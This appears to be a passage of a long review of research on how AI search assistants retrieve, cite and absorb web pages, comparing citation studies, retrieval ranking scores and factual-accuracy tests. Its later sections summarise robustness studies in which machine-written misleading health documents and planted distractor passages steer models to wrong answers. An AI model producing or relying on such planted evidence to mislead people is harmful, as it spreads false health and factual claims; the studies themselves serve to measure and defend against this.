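For *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers over 90 days. They asked 651 questions about home internet service in the United States and 55 about software for architecture, engineering and construction firms. The models they call ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity are GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Sonar, all used through APIs. Their ChatGPT results therefore describe a small OpenAI model with web search, not the consumer product.

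The stored answers contained links but didn't show which pages the models had retrieved and not cited, so Chen and Koudas sent the home-internet questions through the APIs another 13 times and saved the source lists. Only OpenAI's API returned a ranked list. GPT-5.4 nano consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20.

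In the replay, every page that GPT-5.4 nano cited was also in its source list. Chen and Koudas conclude that the model cites a page only after retrieving it, but this match would also occur if OpenAI's software added each cited page to the list. Either way, the lists don't have the kind of gap that Strauss and colleagues found.

A replay can't recover the search behind an earlier answer, because the model writes new queries each time. The Jaccard similarity between two runs of the same question on the same day was 0.027 for the queries and 0.15 for the cited pages. But a replay shows what the system tends to retrieve, so it can help explain citation counts over many answers. How often a page appeared in the replay, and how often it ranked in the top five, accounted for 32% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website. Page features such as length and headings accounted for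 2.8%.

### Brands without a supporting citation

Chen and Koudas also checked whether cited pages supported the brands that GPT-5.4 nano mentioned. In 46% of cases where the model mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, no cited page named that brand. They conclude that models can name brands from memory. As evidence, the model was more likely to mention brands that it also recommended without search, even when the citations supported two brands equally.

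However, the 46% doesn't measure memory, because the model also consulted about 23 pages per question without citing them, and any of those pages could have supplied a brand name. Chen and Koudas also couldn't analyse about a third of the cited pages. Depending on how they handled those, the figure may include brands that a cited page named.

Without search, GPT-5.4 nano named the construction software vendors that the researchers were tracking for only 2% to 16% of the questions. With search, the odds that an answer named a vendor were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with 4.2 times as high for the large internet providers. A little-known vendor's name is closer to a distinguishing detail, since the model rarely produces it without search. These figures are associations, and a cited page may name a vendor because the model had searched for that vendor.

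Memory can also affect which pages the model retrieves. When GPT-5.4 nano already associated a brand with a question, it included the brand in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Suppose a model recalls an internet provider, searches for it by name and cites the page it finds. Neither the source list nor the citation would show that the recommendation began in the model's memory. The page may have confirmed the choice, added details or had no effect.

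### Controlled tests of source order and brand names

Chen and Koudas turned off web search and gave the models fixed sets of sources to separate the effect of position from that of page quality. For each of 100 questions, they took eight real sources from the replay and rotated them so that each appeared once in every position. GPT-5.4 nano cited the first source in 60% of its answers and the last source in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited the source at each position in 57% to 59% of its answers.

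Moving a source thus changed how often GPT-5.4 nano cited it, even though the text stayed the same. But the original search ranking still predicted citations after the researchers rotated the sources, so higher-ranked pages were also more likely to be cited for reasons other than position. The fall from 43.8% to 3.5% in the replay is therefore due partly to position and partly to differences between the pages.

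A second test examined whether brand names affect which products a model chooses. Each prompt contained a real question, descriptions of five products and one outside excerpt about each product, and the model had to choose three products. Chen and Koudas hid or revealed the brand names without changing anything else. To account for random variation, they also measured how much each product's selection rate changed when they repeated the same prompt. Revealing the brand names changed the rates 2.1 times as much as repetition did for GPT-5.4 nano, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini. Publisher names had a smaller effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times the change from repetition, respectively.

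With GPT-5.4 nano, the cable company Spectrum lost 33 percentage points when its name appeared, and Google Fiber gained 12. In another version, the researchers assigned names at random and told the model that the names carried no information. One product description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. An answer can therefore repeat facts from its sources accurately and still depend on what the model already associates with a name. Both tests used small models and artificial prompts, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a consumer assistant.

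### Different results for position

Position predicted citation much less well on ChatGPT's website than in the API replay. Jiang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.561 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.623 for GPT-5.5 Instant. An AUC of 0.623 means that a cited page came before an uncited one in about 62% of pairs. The studies differ in several ways that could affect this result.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and Koudas |
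|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT's website | OpenAI's API |
| Model | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.4 nano |
| Questions | 80 on varied subjects, in English and Chinese | 651 on home internet, in English |
| Pages counted as cited | Selected references and the pages attached to them | Pages linked in the answer |
| Citation rate low in the list | 24.0% and 19.0% beyond position 15 | 3.5% at ranks 11 to 20 |

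ChatGPT's website also cited more pages per answer, which raises the citation rate at every position, but this explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.4 nano cited about 12% of the pages it consulted (3 of 26), and its rate at ranks 11 to 20 was less than a third of that average. GPT-5.5 Instant cited 6.5 pages per answer from at least 23 candidates, so its average rate was no more than about 28%. Its rate beyond position 15 was 19.0%, roughly two-thirds of that figure.

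Different definitions of a cited page may explain some of the rest. If ChatGPT selects a reference near the top of the list and a page attached to it is near the bottom, Jiang and colleagues count both as cited, while Chen and Koudas would count only a page that the answer links to. The model also matters, since changing the order of the sources affected GPT-5.4 nano's citations but not Gemini's. No study has changed the product, model, questions and definition one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

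### Selection and absorption

Citation counts treat a page that supplied half an answer the same as one that supplied a single date. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, April 2026) therefore distinguishes selection, when an assistant chooses a page as a source, from absorption, when the page contributes wording, evidence or structure to the answer. The paper uses a public dataset that Zhang created, with 602 prompts for ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity.

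The dataset's measure of absorption is an influence score:

influence = 0.20 × min(r/3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − f) + 0.20 × c + 0.25 × t + 0.20 × n

Here r is the number of times the answer refers to the page, f is how far into the answer the first reference comes (0 at the start, 1 at the end), and c is the share of paragraphs that the page covers. To compare the texts, t measures shared vocabulary, with more weight on rarer words, and n measures the average overlap in two-word and three-word sequences.

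A page can score well even if the assistant didn't use it. The Varnholt assistant cited the encyclopedia entry twice, although the entry had no effect on the answer's wording. If the first citation is at the very start, and c = 0.5, t = 0.3 and n = 0.1, the entry's score is 0.133 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.02, or about 0.48. The harbour notice, which supplied the details about the ferry and the pier, has no score because the dataset covers only cited pages.

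ChatGPT's cited pages had a mean score of 0.27, compared with about 0.06 for Google and Perplexity. ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, 6.9 per prompt, while Google cited 12.1 and Perplexity 16.4. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as deeper use of fewer sources. But an answer with fewer sources has more room to refer to each one, which raises the score whether or not the model relied on them more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that answer length and the way each product displays citations could also contribute to the difference.

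Encyclopedia pages had a mean score of 0.21 and news pages 0.07, even though news sites were among the most frequently cited. Encyclopedias may well shape answers more than news reports do, but their text is also more likely to resemble what a model learned in training. The score can't show whether the model copied wording from a page or would have produced similar wording without it.

The data have other limits. The score covers only the 76% of cited pages that the software could download, the prompts aren't a random sample of what users ask, and the paper gives no margins of error. Perplexity averaged 16.4 citations per prompt in this dataset, but Chen and Koudas found no links in 96% of Sonar's answers. A difference that large probably reflects differences in the products and in how each study recorded citations, as well as in the questions.

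### Why complete records still don't show use

Even a complete event stream would show only which pages a model may have read and which it cited, not what it would have answered without one of them. If the harbour notice appears at position 17 and is not cited, the record is the same whether the model got "Pier 6" from the notice, the tourist-board page or its training.

The same question can retrieve different pages in different runs, which allows a rough comparison. Suppose a researcher asks about the Varnholt ferry 20 times, and the notice is among the results in 8 runs. "Pier 6" appears in 7 of those answers and in none of the other 12. This would be good evidence that something retrieved in those 8 runs supplied the pier number, but it might not be the notice, because the runs also differ in their queries and their other pages. For example, a query that mentions bicycles might retrieve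 both the notice and the tourist-board page, while a query about opening dates retrieves neither.

A publisher can also experiment on a live assistant by changing its own page. The harbour office could, for example, add a unique reference number to its notice, wait until the assistant's search returns the new version, and look for the number in the answers. Its absence would prove little, because the model might take the pier from the notice and leave out a number that the visitor didn't need. Changing the pier in the notice would be a better test of whether the model uses it for ferry directions, but it would send passengers to the wrong place.

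## Comparisons with retrieval ranking scores

A ranking score describes a list of passages before the model has read any of them, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will base its answers on the top passages. Rank and use tend to go together over many questions. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, cited first-ranked pages far more often than pages below tenth place. But if a test shows that the Varnholt assistant took "Pier 6" from the harbour notice, that doesn't by itself show the travel company that its retriever ranked the notice well.

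### What a ranking score measures

A ranking score measures whether the passages that assessors judged relevant are near the top of the list. A common one is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, give the formula for the top k passages:

DCG@k = Σ (2^rel(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

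Here rel(i) is the assessors' grade for the passage at rank i, with 0 for an irrelevant passage. The logarithm gives a passage less credit the lower it ranks. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering, so nDCG runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a retriever returns five passages about the ferry fare for a bicycle, and only the ferry company's page is relevant, with a grade of 1. If that page is first, DCG is 1/log₂(2) = 1, the best possible value, so nDCG is 1. A cycling blog with a false fare of €4 is fifth. The model reads all five passages and may still take its answer from the blog, even though the ranking has a perfect score.

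If the ferry company's page is fifth instead, nDCG is 1/log₂(6), or about 0.39. The assistant may still tell the visitor that bicycles travel free, and removing the page may confirm that the answer depended on it. The travel company therefore can't use the score to identify the passage the model used for this question, or use that passage to judge how good its retriever is.

The score also depends on what the assessors count as relevant. If they ask only whether a passage is about the question, the blog is relevant too. With the ferry company's page first and the blog fifth, nDCG is (1 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.85. Moving the blog up to second place raises nDCG to 1, so a retriever can improve its score by ranking a false passage higher.

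nDCG's discount for lower ranks suits a person who reads down a list and may stop early, but a language model receives the whole list at once. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages per question in the retriever's order, reverse order and random order. Average accuracy was similar for all three, and most models did slightly better with the top-ranked passages last, which would lower the nDCG score. Order can matter more when passages conflict.

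### Relevance and usefulness

The encyclopedia entry is relevant to the question of when the Varnholt Bridge opened, but it isn't useful to a model that already knows the date. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, measured usefulness, which they call utility, as a relative gain:

utility = (quality with passages − quality without passages) / quality without passages

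For example, if an answer's quality rises from 0.64 to 0.72 when the model receives passages, their utility is 0.08 ÷ 0.64, or 0.125.

The study used 43 questions from the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, and 54 from the 2020 track. Human assessors had graded passages for each question. Llama 3 8B answered each question without passages and with up to 15 passages. These came from a keyword retriever, either alone or followed by a neural reranker. Tian and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the closest passage that the assessors had judged relevant.

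Across questions, nDCG and utility had a small positive correlation, which shrank as the number of passages grew. Some questions had a high nDCG but little or no gain, and the researchers found no evidence of large gains from poorly ranked lists. Relevant passages therefore seem to have been closer to necessary than sufficient for a useful context. Contexts with only irrelevant passages had an average utility between −0.04 and 0.01, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for contexts with only relevant ones.

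As the context grew, average utility generally rose but the correlation fell. Tian and colleagues suggest that the correlation weakens because larger contexts contain more irrelevant passages. Another possibility is that most lists of 15 passages contain something helpful, so differences in their ranking matter less.

The study's quality measure should have favoured a strong correlation, because an answer that copies a relevant passage will closely resemble one. This makes the weak result more convincing. But the study tested only one small model on 43 questions, and with that sample size a measured correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.5.

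### Reordering passages and leaving them out

Song and colleagues tested whether a better ranking leads to better answers. They used 2,724 questions from Natural Questions that had both relevance labels and reference answers. A keyword retriever supplied the same five candidate passages each time, and Qwen2.5 7B wrote the answers. They varied only the order of the passages and the rule for admitting them to the context, with a limit of one or five passages.

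The table shows four of their seven methods, with answers scored by F1 (word overlap).

| Method | nDCG, one passage | F1, one passage | nDCG, up to five | F1, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword retriever's order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Reranker trained on relevance | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Pruning, lenient threshold | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| Pruning, strict threshold | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

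Strict pruning had the lowest nDCG and the best answers. Song and colleagues report that the Spearman correlation between nDCG and F1 was weak with one passage and negative with five. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

The two pruning methods account for much of this mismatch. Across the average scores of all seven methods, the Spearman correlation is 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with five. Without the pruning methods, it is 0.90 and −0.30. Among the remaining methods, those that ranked better led to better answers when the model received only the top passage. When it received all five, reordering them hardly changed the answers, and the −0.30 reflects F1 differences of less than 0.004.

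Song and colleagues' pruning method measures how uncertain the model is about its next words with and without each passage. It keeps a passage only if the passage reduces that uncertainty by at least the threshold. When the prompt had room for one passage, strict pruning cut the average prompt on Natural Questions from 216 tokens to 104. A passage is about 155 tokens long, so the model must have received no passage for roughly 70% of the questions.

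If an empty context scores zero, as an irrelevant passage does, a method that admits few passages will have a low nDCG even if it chooses them well. By the same rough arithmetic, about 15% of the passages that strict pruning admitted had a relevance label, compared with 5% of the keyword retriever's first choices. The better answers may have come partly from choosing better passages and partly from letting the model rely on its memory.

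A passage can lower the model's uncertainty and still be wrong. The cycling blog could make the model very sure that the fare is €4, and the pruning method would then include the blog.

### Distracting passages

Leaving passages out can help because some irrelevant passages do harm, a difference that nDCG ignores. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied passages that are related to a question and don't answer it but can still mislead the model. They gave a model one irrelevant passage p with a question q and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

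DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model declines 90% of the time, the effect is 0.1. The effect also rises when the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question.

One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The researchers had a language model write a distracting passage, which called it a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, even though another passage in the context named the right one. The distracting effect of the passage was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

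For questions from Natural Questions, Amiraz and colleagues then placed a distracting passage beside the correct one and averaged the results over both orders. A hard distractor has an effect above 0.8, and a weak one below 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
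| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Across all seven models in the study, a hard distractor lowered performance by about 6 to 11 percentage points. If the correct passage is first and the distractor second, nDCG is 1 whether the distractor is weak or hard.

Irrelevant passages also tend to be more distracting the higher a retriever ranks them. Adding a reranker made the ones near the top even more distracting, presumably because a passage that resembles an answer can mislead both the reranker and the language model. The page about the other Varnholt Bridge could be such a passage, since it matches the name and might give an opening year. A better retriever can therefore bring in more relevant passages but also irrelevant ones that do more harm, which offsets some of the benefit.

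### Scores that count facts

Ranking scores can predict answer quality much better when they measure whether the retrieved passages contain the facts an answer needs. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) studied scores based on nuggets, the individual facts that a complete answer should contain. Subtopic recall is the share of these facts that appear anywhere in the retrieved passages. α-nDCG, a variant of nDCG, also accounts for rank and gives less credit for a fact that a higher-ranked passage already contains.

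Suppose a complete answer to the Varnholt question needs three facts: the cycle lane is closed, the ferry leaves from Pier 6, and bicycles travel free. One retriever returns three passages that all say the lane is closed. Another returns one passage for each fact. Every passage is relevant, so ordinary nDCG is 1 for both lists. Subtopic recall is 1/3 for the repetitive list and 1 for the varied one. If α-nDCG halves the credit for a fact each time it is repeated, the repetitive list scores

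(1 + 0.5/log₂(3) + 0.25/log₂(4)) / (1 + 1/log₂(3) + 1/log₂(4)) ≈ 0.68

and the varied list scores 1.

Samuel and colleagues tested 15 combinations of retriever and reranker on two tasks. One task had 19 detailed requests for reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian news, and the other had 55 short questions. Llama 70B wrote the answers in four pipelines, which differed mainly in how they searched. The researchers measured the share of needed facts in each answer, counting a fact only if the answer cited a document containing it. The table gives the correlations between this share and two retrieval scores, α-nDCG and ordinary nDCG based on relevance.

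| Pipeline | Reports, α-nDCG | Reports, nDCG | Short questions, α-nDCG | Short questions, nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Repeated rounds of search | 0.33 | −0.02 | not tested | not tested |

α-nDCG was clearly the better predictor on the reports, where relevance was almost no help. Relevance did nearly as well as α-nDCG on the short questions, probably because one good passage can often supply most of an answer. Even the strongest correlations were moderate. They also combine results from different topics, so part of each correlation may exist because some topics are easier both to search for and to write about.

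The correlations are often higher when each retriever's scores are averaged over all the topics, and a company choosing between retrievers needs this kind of comparison. For reports written from one query, the averaged α-nDCG scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the coverage of facts in the answers, which supports using a fact-coverage score to choose a retriever. But ordinary relevance nDCG did just as well, at 0.85, so the advantage that counting facts had on individual topics didn't always extend to averages. There were also only 15 combinations, so one outlier can change the result a lot. The 0.81 correlation falls to about 0.67 without the plain keyword retriever, which was the worst on both measures.

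The link was weaker in pipelines that searched more, with a correlation between averages of only 0.29 for reports written after repeated rounds of search. The researchers scored each retriever on the original request, but these pipelines also wrote further queries, so the model received some passages from result lists that the score didn't cover. The same problem arises with assistants such as ChatGPT that rewrite the user's question.

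### Why the results differ

Samuel and colleagues used the same list of facts to score the passages and the answers. If a retriever misses the passage about Pier 6, its score drops for that fact, and the model can hardly score on it either because it has nothing suitable to cite. The model therefore can't easily make up for poor retrieval from memory. In a different evaluation that didn't require citations, the 0.81 fell to 0.68.

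In the 2025 studies by Song and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, the retrieval score and the outcome were less closely related. Relevance labels don't show whether a second relevant passage adds anything to the first. A short answer in Natural Questions may need only one fact, so four more relevant passages can't improve it much and may add distracting text. The model may also be able to supply that fact without retrieval, and then even an ideal ranking has little effect on the answer. A report that needs a dozen facts from foreign-language news depends much more on the retriever.

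In one of Samuel and colleagues' experiments, the model's memory probably weakened the link between retrieval scores and article quality. The model wrote articles about major news events from videos, using 10 retrieval combinations. Higher α-nDCG scores were associated with more accurate articles (a correlation of 0.65) but less complete ones (−0.58). Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew about the events and used the videos to check what it knew. But the completeness scores ranged only from 86.6 to 90.9, so the negative correlation reflects small differences.

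A score predicts answers best when it measures the information the task requires, the model can't supply that information from memory, and the passages scored are the ones the model receives. Ordinary nDCG meets these conditions in some systems but not others, so the findings are compatible.

### Predicting usefulness for one question

An operator has no relevance labels for a visitor's new question and has to estimate whether the retrieved passages will help. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tests how well software can do this. Its first example is the question of who has won the most NBA MVP awards. Llama 3 8B correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" without any passages. It did not give the correct answer when it was given a passage labelled relevant, which said that a player had won the award a record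 six times but didn't name him.

The study used three retrievers and the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions. It defined usefulness as the F1 score with passages minus the F1 score without them. The researchers trained a simple formula on separate questions to predict this from several kinds of evidence:

- estimates of relevance, based on the retriever's scores and the similarity of the passages
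- how predictable the passages were to the language model, given the question
- how readable and informative the passages were in general
- how confident the model was in its finished answer

With two passages per question, the best Spearman correlation between predicted and actual usefulness was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the quality of the answer itself. Usefulness is harder to predict because it also depends on what the model would have written without the passages. If predicted and actual usefulness both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 would mean picking the more useful of two contexts about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

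The software could only estimate relevance, so these weak correlations don't measure the value of human relevance judgments. The predictions available before the model answered became less accurate as the context grew from 2 to 10 passages. The model's confidence in its answer became a better predictor, but an operator can measure it only after the model has answered.

In this study, the three retrievers led to average F1 scores of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.48. The choice of retriever therefore mattered a great deal on average, but its effect on any one question was hard to predict.

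Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 1,500 questions. All 11 models scored above 80% on a measure of how often an answer with retrieval was at least as good as one without it. But an answer that is already wrong without retrieval can't get worse, so this measure overstates how safe retrieval is. For Mistral Large, retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one on about 14% of all questions. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory, that would be nearly a quarter of its correct answers (14 ÷ 60). Adding more passages improved some answers and worsened others, even when average accuracy rose.

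## Comparisons with factual accuracy

A false passage can make an answer wrong even when the model reports it accurately. In the Varnholt example, the €4 ferry fare passes every test of use and citation, but it is wrong because bicycles travel free.

### Four combinations

A faithful citation, which requires both support and a causal effect, can be attached to a true or a false statement. So can an unfaithful one. These examples adapt the Varnholt answer:

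| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful citation | Bicycles cross by ferry from Pier 6. The model took this from the harbour notice and cites it. | The fare is €4. The model took this from the blog and cites it. |
| Unfaithful citation | The bridge opened in 1931. The model recalled this from training and cites the encyclopedia entry. | The bridge is 900 metres long. The model misremembered this and cites the encyclopedia entry, which doesn't give a length. |

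A reader who accepted only faithfully cited statements would accept the wrong fare and reject the correct year.

A simple formula shows when greater reliance on passages improves accuracy. Let u be the share of answers that the model takes from passages, s the share of those passages that are correct, and m the model's accuracy from memory. If the model relies on correct and incorrect passages equally often, then

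accuracy = u × s + (1 − u) × m

Relying more on retrieved passages raises accuracy only if they are right more often than the model's memory. For example, if the passages are right 70% of the time and memory 85%, raising the share of answers taken from passages from 50% to 90% lowers accuracy from 77.5% to 71.5%.

### Health questions

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured how the documents a model receives affect its accuracy. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Human assessors had labelled web documents for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical consensus). The researchers added six kinds of misleading document written by a language model.

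In the main experiment, six models answered each question with one document at a time. Another language model judged whether each answer took the correct side. The table shows accuracy on the 27 general health questions in neutral wording. The last column gives accuracy with documents that a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Written to mislead |
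|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

All six models clearly used the documents, and GPT-4.1 gave up many correct answers that it could produce without one. The figures also show how good a document collection has to be. If a share h of documents is helpful and the rest are harmful, a single document improves GPT-4.1's accuracy only when

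98.2h + 37.7(1 − h) > 88.9

This requires h to be above about 85%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered fewer questions correctly without documents, the threshold is 56%. Both thresholds are rough estimates, because a single question changes the accuracy without documents by 3.7 percentage points.

Some misleading documents lowered accuracy less than others. GPT-4.1 scored 60.7% with machine-rewritten versions of harmful documents, higher than with the human-written ones. It scored 34.5% when a language model had reversed the facts in a helpful document. Models also did better on COVID-19 questions, where accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 31.1% with documents written from scratch to mislead. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more heavily against COVID-19 misinformation, but they didn't test this.

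The researchers also asked each question in two other ways, one implying the correct answer and the other implying the wrong one. For instance, Dupixent treats eczema, but in the misleading version the user says they don't believe it does. Without a document, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions was 92.5% when the wording implied the correct answer and 66.7% when it implied the wrong one. A helpful document raised the second figure to 93.0%. The paper reports that the wordings ranked in the same order throughout, but its tables contain exceptions. With the rewritten documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better when the wording implied the wrong answer.

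Only GPT-4.1 received mixed evidence. When the wording implied the correct answer, its accuracy with a document written to mislead was 1.7%. Adding a helpful document raised its accuracy to 39.1% if the helpful document came first and 45.0% if it came second. The model scored 92.5% with no documents, so the helpful document restored less than half of the lost accuracy.

The balance of helpful and misleading passages also affected accuracy in larger sets. Accuracy was often 100% with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, but 4.35% with eight passages written to mislead and two helpful ones, even though the wording implied the correct answer. The majority always came first in these sets, so position may also have affected accuracy.

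In a more realistic test, a ranking model chose ten passages from the whole collection, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral general health questions correctly. The machine-written misleading documents made up about 77% of the collection but supplied about 94% of the chosen passages. An ordinary web search would probably return far fewer such documents.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, includes these experiments and adds a study of claim verification. Five models judged scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours reported by journalists. Their verdicts often reversed when the evidence switched between supporting and opposing a claim, and the order of the documents also affected the results.

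### Impossible statistics

The health experiments don't show whether models check the reasoning behind a document's conclusion. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with simulated workplace chats. Four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented the estimate. They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

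SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources' estimates. If the others average 82%, the analyst's estimate is 49% and the model's is 55%, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82. The index is 0 when the model's estimate equals the others' average and 1 when it equals the analyst's estimate.

In some messages, the analyst gave only a number. In others, the analyst described a suitable method and included valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. One message with impossible statistics reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow.

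When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with giving only a number. Technical language about an unsuitable method had little effect. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average. The table compares valid and impossible statistics under the same description of the method.

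| Model | SPI, valid statistics | SPI, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Overall, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't apply this ability when they combine sources.

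The evidence for that conclusion varies by scenario. In the marketing scenario, no model identified the impossible statistic in more than 23% of its reviews, even when it saw only the analyst's message, so the models may have lacked the knowledge to do so. In the customer scenario, the models caught the flaw in almost every review, and some discounted the statistic. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst 72% of the four sources' total influence with valid statistics, and 60% both with impossible statistics and with none. It therefore treated the impossible interval as if it were missing, as Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should.

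The best support comes from a scenario about disease rates. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the analyst's message alone, it identified the impossible correlation 96% of the time. But when it combined the sources, the analyst had more influence with that correlation (84%) than with a valid one (75%).

Pradhan and Goley report the same overall pattern with reasoning turned on and off. In the customer scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its reasoning texts but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

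Pradhan and Goley say that a checklist naming the kinds of statistical error in the test made models sceptical of good and bad evidence alike. However, GPT-5.4's index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones, so its scepticism looks fairly selective. An operator would rarely know in advance which errors to list. The sources in the test were chat messages, so the size of these effects may differ for retrieved passages.

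### Unreliable sources

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models follow instructions to evaluate their sources and discard untrustworthy ones. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address.

The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should decline to answer. In the second, a reliable document contradicts an unreliable one. In the third, the model summarizes a reliable document and an unreliable one, and should leave out the unreliable document's facts. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source and, in the last two tasks, Britannica as the reliable one.

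| Model | Only source | Contradicts Britannica | Summary with Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica when it disagreed with the fan fiction, but almost always repeated the fan fiction when it had no alternative. Success at resolving conflicts doesn't show that a model will reject a bad source when it has no other source. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source, then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

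The error rates don't always mean that a model repeated something false. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested pairs of real news articles with contradictory facts inserted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 24%. But it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which counts as an error in this test, so it rarely gave the unreliable article's version.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but later results suggest that the problem persists. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. Overall, how far models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

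A model might misjudge a source's reliability, or judge it correctly but fail to act on that judgment. When the prompt asked models to rate each source first, the correlation was 0.089 with the source's measured reliability and 0.46 with the models' own ratings. This suggests that misjudgment was a large part of the problem. Models could say which sources were better in the SMeL Test, but Britannica and fan fiction are much easier to tell apart than two news sites. In pilot experiments for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), models struggled to distinguish websites of medium credibility from those of low or high credibility. The source-label preferences that Schuster and colleagues found therefore don't necessarily reflect accurate judgments of reliability.

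*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) removes the need to judge reliability by stating it in the prompt. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options after reading a prediction from a source with accuracy r. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the predicted option by

3r / (1 − r)

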